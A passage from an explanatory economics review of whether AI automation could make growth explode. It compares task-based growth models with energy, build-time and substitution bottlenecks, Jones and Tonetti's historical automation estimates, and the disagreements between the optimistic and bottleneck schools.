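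To check whether this would be enough if ideas keep getting harder to find, suppose a century of progress means that productivity grows by 1% a year for 100 years, or 2.7-fold in total. To achieve this in ten years, productivity would have to grow by 10% a year. With β at 3.1, research effort would have to jump tenfold at the start and then rise another 22-fold over the decade as research got harder, ending at about 220 times its original level. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would reach that level less than two years after matching people's effort. If doubling effort raised the pace of progress by only 41%, effort would have to reach about 2,200 times its original level, which would take AI only eight or nine months longer.

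The estimate's weak point is therefore its assumption that AI's thinking is equivalent to research effort as a whole, not its treatment of diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that experiments and other physical work could slow progress, but they expect AI to find ways around many of these obstacles, much as Amodei does for biology, so Jones's reply to Amodei applies here too.

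### Energy, materials and time to build

Even if machines did all the work, they would still need energy, materials and space. Trammell and Korinek argue that these limits are far away. Natural resources account for less than 5% of the economy's income, and that share is not clearly rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics are spread widely through the Earth's crust, so with enough energy, machines could mine them even where concentrations are low.

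Their model also shows how a scarce resource would affect growth if σ between resources and everything else were 1. With a resource share of 5%, fully automating production would raise the share of output that depends on machines from about a third to 95%. By the formula for automated goods, technology improving by 1% a year would then produce 20% growth instead of 1.5%. The resource limit keeps growth from rising further if technology improves at a steady rate, but growth can still explode if machines also do the research.

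The small share of income that goes to resources, however, is only weak evidence that they will stay unimportant. If machines cannot easily make up for a lack of energy, so that σ is below 1, energy will take a growing share of income as machines multiply, until it limits output. Further growth would then depend on research into using energy more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would eventually slow in this case if β is high, even with production and research fully automated.

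In the 62-year example, if energy use grew in step with output, then after about 54 years the economy would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. By then, capital would be growing by 40% a year and output would be 5,000 times as large as at the start. Practical limits would come sooner, since nobody could cover the whole planet with perfect solar panels. But even if growth stopped once output had risen 100-fold, which would take about 42 years, the world would have changed enormously. The energy limit is therefore a strong objection to infinite growth but a much weaker one to a long period of rising growth.

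Aghion and colleagues point to natural laws that no amount of intelligence can change. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, because thermodynamics limits the share of heat they can turn into work. If an essential task has such a limit and σ is below 1, that task eventually determines how fast the economy can grow, even with superintelligent AI. AI might still find another way to reach the same goal, just as solar cells produce electricity without a heat engine.

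Building time could limit growth long before energy does. If a set of factories takes two years to build an equal set, capital cannot grow by more than about 41% a year, however much is invested. Better designs could shorten the two years, but developing and testing them also takes time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

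Trammell builds such a limit into the usual equation for ideas by adding the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates many AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, growth explodes as in the standard models. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential progress, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

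Nobody has yet measured which of these cases applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The experiment would show how large a group can get before its agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that limit.

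## Growth models with lasting bottlenecks, and the record of past automation

Machines have been taking over tasks for well over a century, and growth has not exploded. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived. In an essay discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the people who use these computers are not 100 million times as productive.

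Even great inventions may not raise the growth rate, or growth may have slowed without them because ideas were getting harder to find. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) allows for the second possibility, in which AI is the latest great idea and keeps growth at 2% for a while longer.

### Where past growth came from

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study how much automation contributed to growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital do not explain. In American private business, it grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Their model has a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling the soil or painting a car. People or machines can do each task, and a company switches to machines once they are cheaper.

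The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment the machine costs exactly as much as the worker. The gain comes afterwards. Suppose a task costs $100 either way in the year of the switch, and machines then improve 3.6% a year faster than people. Twenty years later, a machine does for about $49 what would still cost $100 by hand. This gives two sources of growth:

productivity growth = (better workers and everything else) + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead over people in yearly improvement)

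For 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, so machines' faster improvement accounts for all of the growth. Other changes slightly reduced it.

No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimated how automated each task was at different dates. Machines' average share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. People's share therefore fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year.

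Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. The tasks they already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have dropped almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements to the machines would then have made hardly any difference. The economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth, with productivity rising by about 12% over the 73 years instead of 2.4-fold.

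The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with no new tasks to do. This is doubtful, and Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have worked on other things. But the calculation helps explain the 2% record. Growth depended on extending automation to new tasks, because improving a machine for an old task was worth less and less.

### How far the history depends on ChatGPT and σ

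The 87% relies on ChatGPT's estimates and on an assumed σ of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti show what happens when either changes.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, in points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Growth from better workers and everything else (at most) | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not given |

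A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. Automation remains the main source of growth under any of these values of σ, but not if the automation rate is halved. To fit the data, machines would then need to have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and automation's guaranteed contribution would be 0.35 × 0.1, or less than 0.04 of the 1.2 points. The main historical result therefore depends on a language model's rough estimate of how much of the work machines did in 1950. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers could change.

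The assumed σ has better support. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies in which σ between capital and labour averages 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ between tasks. Computers' share of American business income also fits a σ below 1, since it rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0% as computing became vastly cheaper. All this evidence concerns the economy as a whole, though, and the estimates for AI research ranged from about zero to well above 1.

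### Unlimited productivity in part of the economy

If AI made some tasks free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to half of all labour, which is about a third of GDP and stands for everything a remote worker could do with a computer. The last row below extends the calculation to all labour.

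| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour | 1/3 | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All labour | 2/3 | 1.6 times | 3 times | 27 times |

The paper thus finds that unlimited cognitive work would make the economy 18% larger when σ is 0.3. In his later essay, according to Conversable Economist, Charles Jones takes cognitive labour to be half of all inputs and gets a gain of 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2, so the tighter bottlenecks roughly offset the larger share of free work.

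Benjamin Jones's formula for research gives a bigger gain for the same values of s and σ. With s at 1/3 and σ at 1/2, unlimited design raised his laboratory's output 2.25-fold, compared with 1.5-fold here. He raises 1/(1 − s) to the power 1/(1 − σ) instead of σ/(1 − σ). The exponents differ by 1, so his gain is always larger by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 1.5 in this case. The extra factor arises because his laboratory stopped paying for design and spent the money on more testing. A single laboratory can do that by hiring testers away from other employers, but a whole economy can't, so here the people and machines in the rest of the economy stay where they are.

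But people who lose cognitive jobs can retrain. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the labour there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19% to 48%. The formula also leaves out investment. An economy that became 19% richer could build more machines, and in the explosive models this kind of feedback matters more than the initial gain.

### Two projections and three endings

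Jones and Tonetti model a feedback loop in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set the research difficulty exponent, β, at 3, close to the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy.

In the first projection, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep their 3.6-point lead over people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. The January draft put this gain at 19%, which suggests the figures are not yet settled.

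In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In a newer version, "Moore's Law Everywhere", from Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040. These are upper limits more than forecasts. The simulation in the March paper begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the historical average.

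What happens in the very long run depends on the last tasks.

| The last human tasks | Machines' share of income | Growth, if AI continues past patterns | Growth, if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | Falls to zero | Rises, then falls towards 0.5% | Rises, then falls towards 0.5% |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | Rises towards 19% | Explodes |
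| Machines eventually do everything | Rises to 100% | Explodes | Explodes |

The 0.5% in the first row is the assumed rate at which people get better at their own tasks. Once everything else is plentiful, output can grow no faster than that.

If AI continues the pattern of past automation, the three growth paths look the same for about 75 years. Even with perfect growth statistics, an economist in 2090 might not know whether growth would eventually explode or fall to 0.5%.

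The 19% in the middle row comes from the same arithmetic as the extra dollar in the explosive models. If Φ is the combined strength of all the feedback and the population grows by 1% a year, then

long-run growth = 1% × Φ/(1 − Φ)

Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the historical pattern. Growth would settle at 9% if Φ were 0.9, and would explode if it were above 1. They also give an approximation that links Φ to the data:

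Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of workers + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of GDP

With workers improving by 0.5% a year, automation at 1.7% and GDP growth at 3%, Φ is close to 1 when σ is 0.3. If σ were 0.1, Φ would be about 0.8 and long-run growth would be 4%. If σ were 0.5, Φ would be about 1.3 and growth would explode even without faster automation. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate were twice the true rate, Φ would be below 0.6 and growth would eventually slow to little more than 1%. The model is therefore much better evidence that an acceleration would start slowly than that it would end at any particular growth rate.

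### Research or ordinary work?

In this model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over both at the same pace. Many AI companies expect research to be automated first and its automation to matter most. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will instead come from automating ordinary work.

They argue, in part, that formal research contributes less to productivity than people think, because new technology also needs infrastructure, tools, and workers who can install it and get it working. A company that does research captures only part of the benefit, which weakens its incentive to use AI for research. They also think research jobs are harder to automate than they look. Besides reasoning, a researcher has to take the initiative, deal with images and objects, and keep a long project coherent. An AI that could do all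 this could also do most other jobs, which make up a far larger part of the economy than research does.

A rough calculation supports their claim about the totals. If labour earns 65% of income and σ is 1, doubling the labour in every ordinary job would immediately raise output by 57%. If β is 3.1 and productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year, permanently doubling research effort would raise productivity about 8% above that path after ten years and 25% above it in the very long run.

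But doubling research is much cheaper, because research costs about 3% of GDP. The same extra labour in ordinary jobs would raise output by only about 3%. So if AI workers were scarce, each would eventually add more in research, even though ordinary work offers the larger total gain. Companies might not put them there, though, because the benefits arrive late and go largely to others.

Critics of Erdil and Barnett reply that the past contribution of research is a poor guide to its future contribution because human limits have held it back. People can keep only a few things in mind at once and think hard for only a few hours a day, and they need nearly three decades to become scientists. The same limits slow the adoption of new technology. Critics also expect companies to automate research early, because artificial researchers could then work out how to automate everything else. This second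 reply is strong if AI can do whole research jobs before it can do most others, but Erdil and Barnett doubt that it can.

Others object that curing diseases would be worth more to people than extra output. Erdil and Barnett's claim is about output, so both sides could be right. Commenting on growth forecasts in general, Conversable Economist similarly suggests that several more decades of healthy life might matter more than any effect on GDP.

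### Slower growth without scarce tasks

Some models give reasons to doubt an explosion even in research itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) uses American data to simulate three roles for AI. When AI only makes researchers more productive, growth explodes only if the population keeps growing, and collapses if the population shrinks. When AI increases the effective number of researchers, growth can explode, stay constant or collapse, depending on how hard new ideas are to find. When AI helps researchers build on earlier discoveries, growth may surge briefly and then settle down.

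Almeida and colleagues conclude that explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year, would need an unlikely combination of parameter values and is not imminent. They set aside AI that could match people at everything, which they considered science fiction in January 2024, so their result is evidence about partial automation and does not contradict the models in which machines do every task.

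Their review of earlier work also shows how uncertain β is. Klüppel and Knott, whom they cite, estimate that existing knowledge makes further discoveries easier, which corresponds to a β slightly below zero instead of 3.1. The two agree that research productivity has fallen, but suspect the cause is that companies have become worse at organising research. If so, better management might restore some of the lost productivity, and explosive growth would need much less automation than a β of 3.1 implies.

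Almeida and colleagues also cite Charles Jones's estimate that population growth has contributed only 0.3 percentage points of America's 2% growth. Much of the rest came from better education and a rising share of people in research, neither of which can increase forever. As those sources run out, growth could fall towards 0.3%, so AI would contribute a lot even if it only kept growth at 2%.

The slowdown in *Bridging Distant Ideas* comes from competition, because AI helps a company's rivals as well as the company. In a hypothetical example with an interest rate of 5%, a safe invention earns $10 million a year and loses its market to a newer product at a rate of 5% a year. A bolder invention earns $16 million a year but loses its market at a rate of 10%, because it gives rivals more to build on. The bold invention is worth about $107 million and the safe one $100 million. If AI makes rivals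 four times as fast, those rates rise to 20% for the safe invention and 40% for the bold one, and their values fall to $40 million and about $36 million.

In the paper's main simulation, companies combine the most distant ideas when machines do about 80% of research tasks. Beyond that point, companies shift to safer projects, but knowledge still grows faster because inventions come more often. A second simulation assumes that distant ideas open up more opportunities and that new competitors enter more easily. Companies then start to shift to safer projects when machines do about 25% of the tasks, and knowledge grows fastest when machines do about 70%.

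This decline comes from how companies earn money from inventions, and longer patents or public funding could reduce it. No scarce task causes the decline, because the model sets σ at 1.

### Where the two schools disagree

Both schools accept that growth can explode once machines do everything, and both include the feedback between ideas and machines. Their forecasts differ because of three assumptions.

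| | Models with explosive growth | Models with lasting bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Often 1, so plentiful tasks make up for scarce ones | Well below 1, often 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Speed of automation | AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did | Starts from the historical pace and rises gradually |
| The last human tasks | Machines do them soon, or they hardly matter | People do them for decades, perhaps always |

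The value of σ matters most while automation is partial. Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold for explosive growth requires a σ of 1. At σ = 0.3, even unlimited productivity in a third of the economy gives only a one-time gain of 19%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to the economists' belief in such bottlenecks.

But a low σ does not rule out an explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes at σ = 0.3 if machines improve fast enough, though the explosion takes about 40 years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) therefore argues that the real disagreement is about the speed of automation. Once machines do the scarce tasks, people's slow improvement cannot hold back growth, whatever σ is. The essay predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, based on a forecast that robots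 will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030.

That would be a sharp break with the past. By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, as they have historically, people's share would fall to 1% around 2196. For it to fall that far by 2040, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the historical rate.

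Bayesian Investor points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to include most of the effect of AI that can learn many different tasks. This is a fair objection to extrapolating the old trend. The length of software tasks that AI can finish has grown tenfold a year, which shows that a break with past rates is possible. The evidence for such a break in physical work is weaker, because robots, though improving quickly, still cannot do most benchmark tasks reliably. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race showed that they could work.

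Fast automation can also make a limited gain look like explosive growth. A 19% rise in output adds less than one point a year to growth if it takes 20 years, but about 19 points if it arrives in one. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, consider several scenarios for the next few years. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP grows by 15% a year. We could not tell from a few years of such growth whether it could continue.

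Better forecasts of AI's abilities would settle only part of this disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Two economists who expect the same AI in 2030 can still disagree about how quickly companies would use it and how much the tasks it could not do would limit growth.

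The last tasks to be automated are the hardest to forecast. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for several decades, including looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor replies that growth may not require automating all of these. Output of robots and power stations might grow very fast even if kindergartens were not automated. But if people kept spending a growing share of their income on care and teaching, as they did when other goods became cheap, GDP would rise much more slowly than the number of robots.
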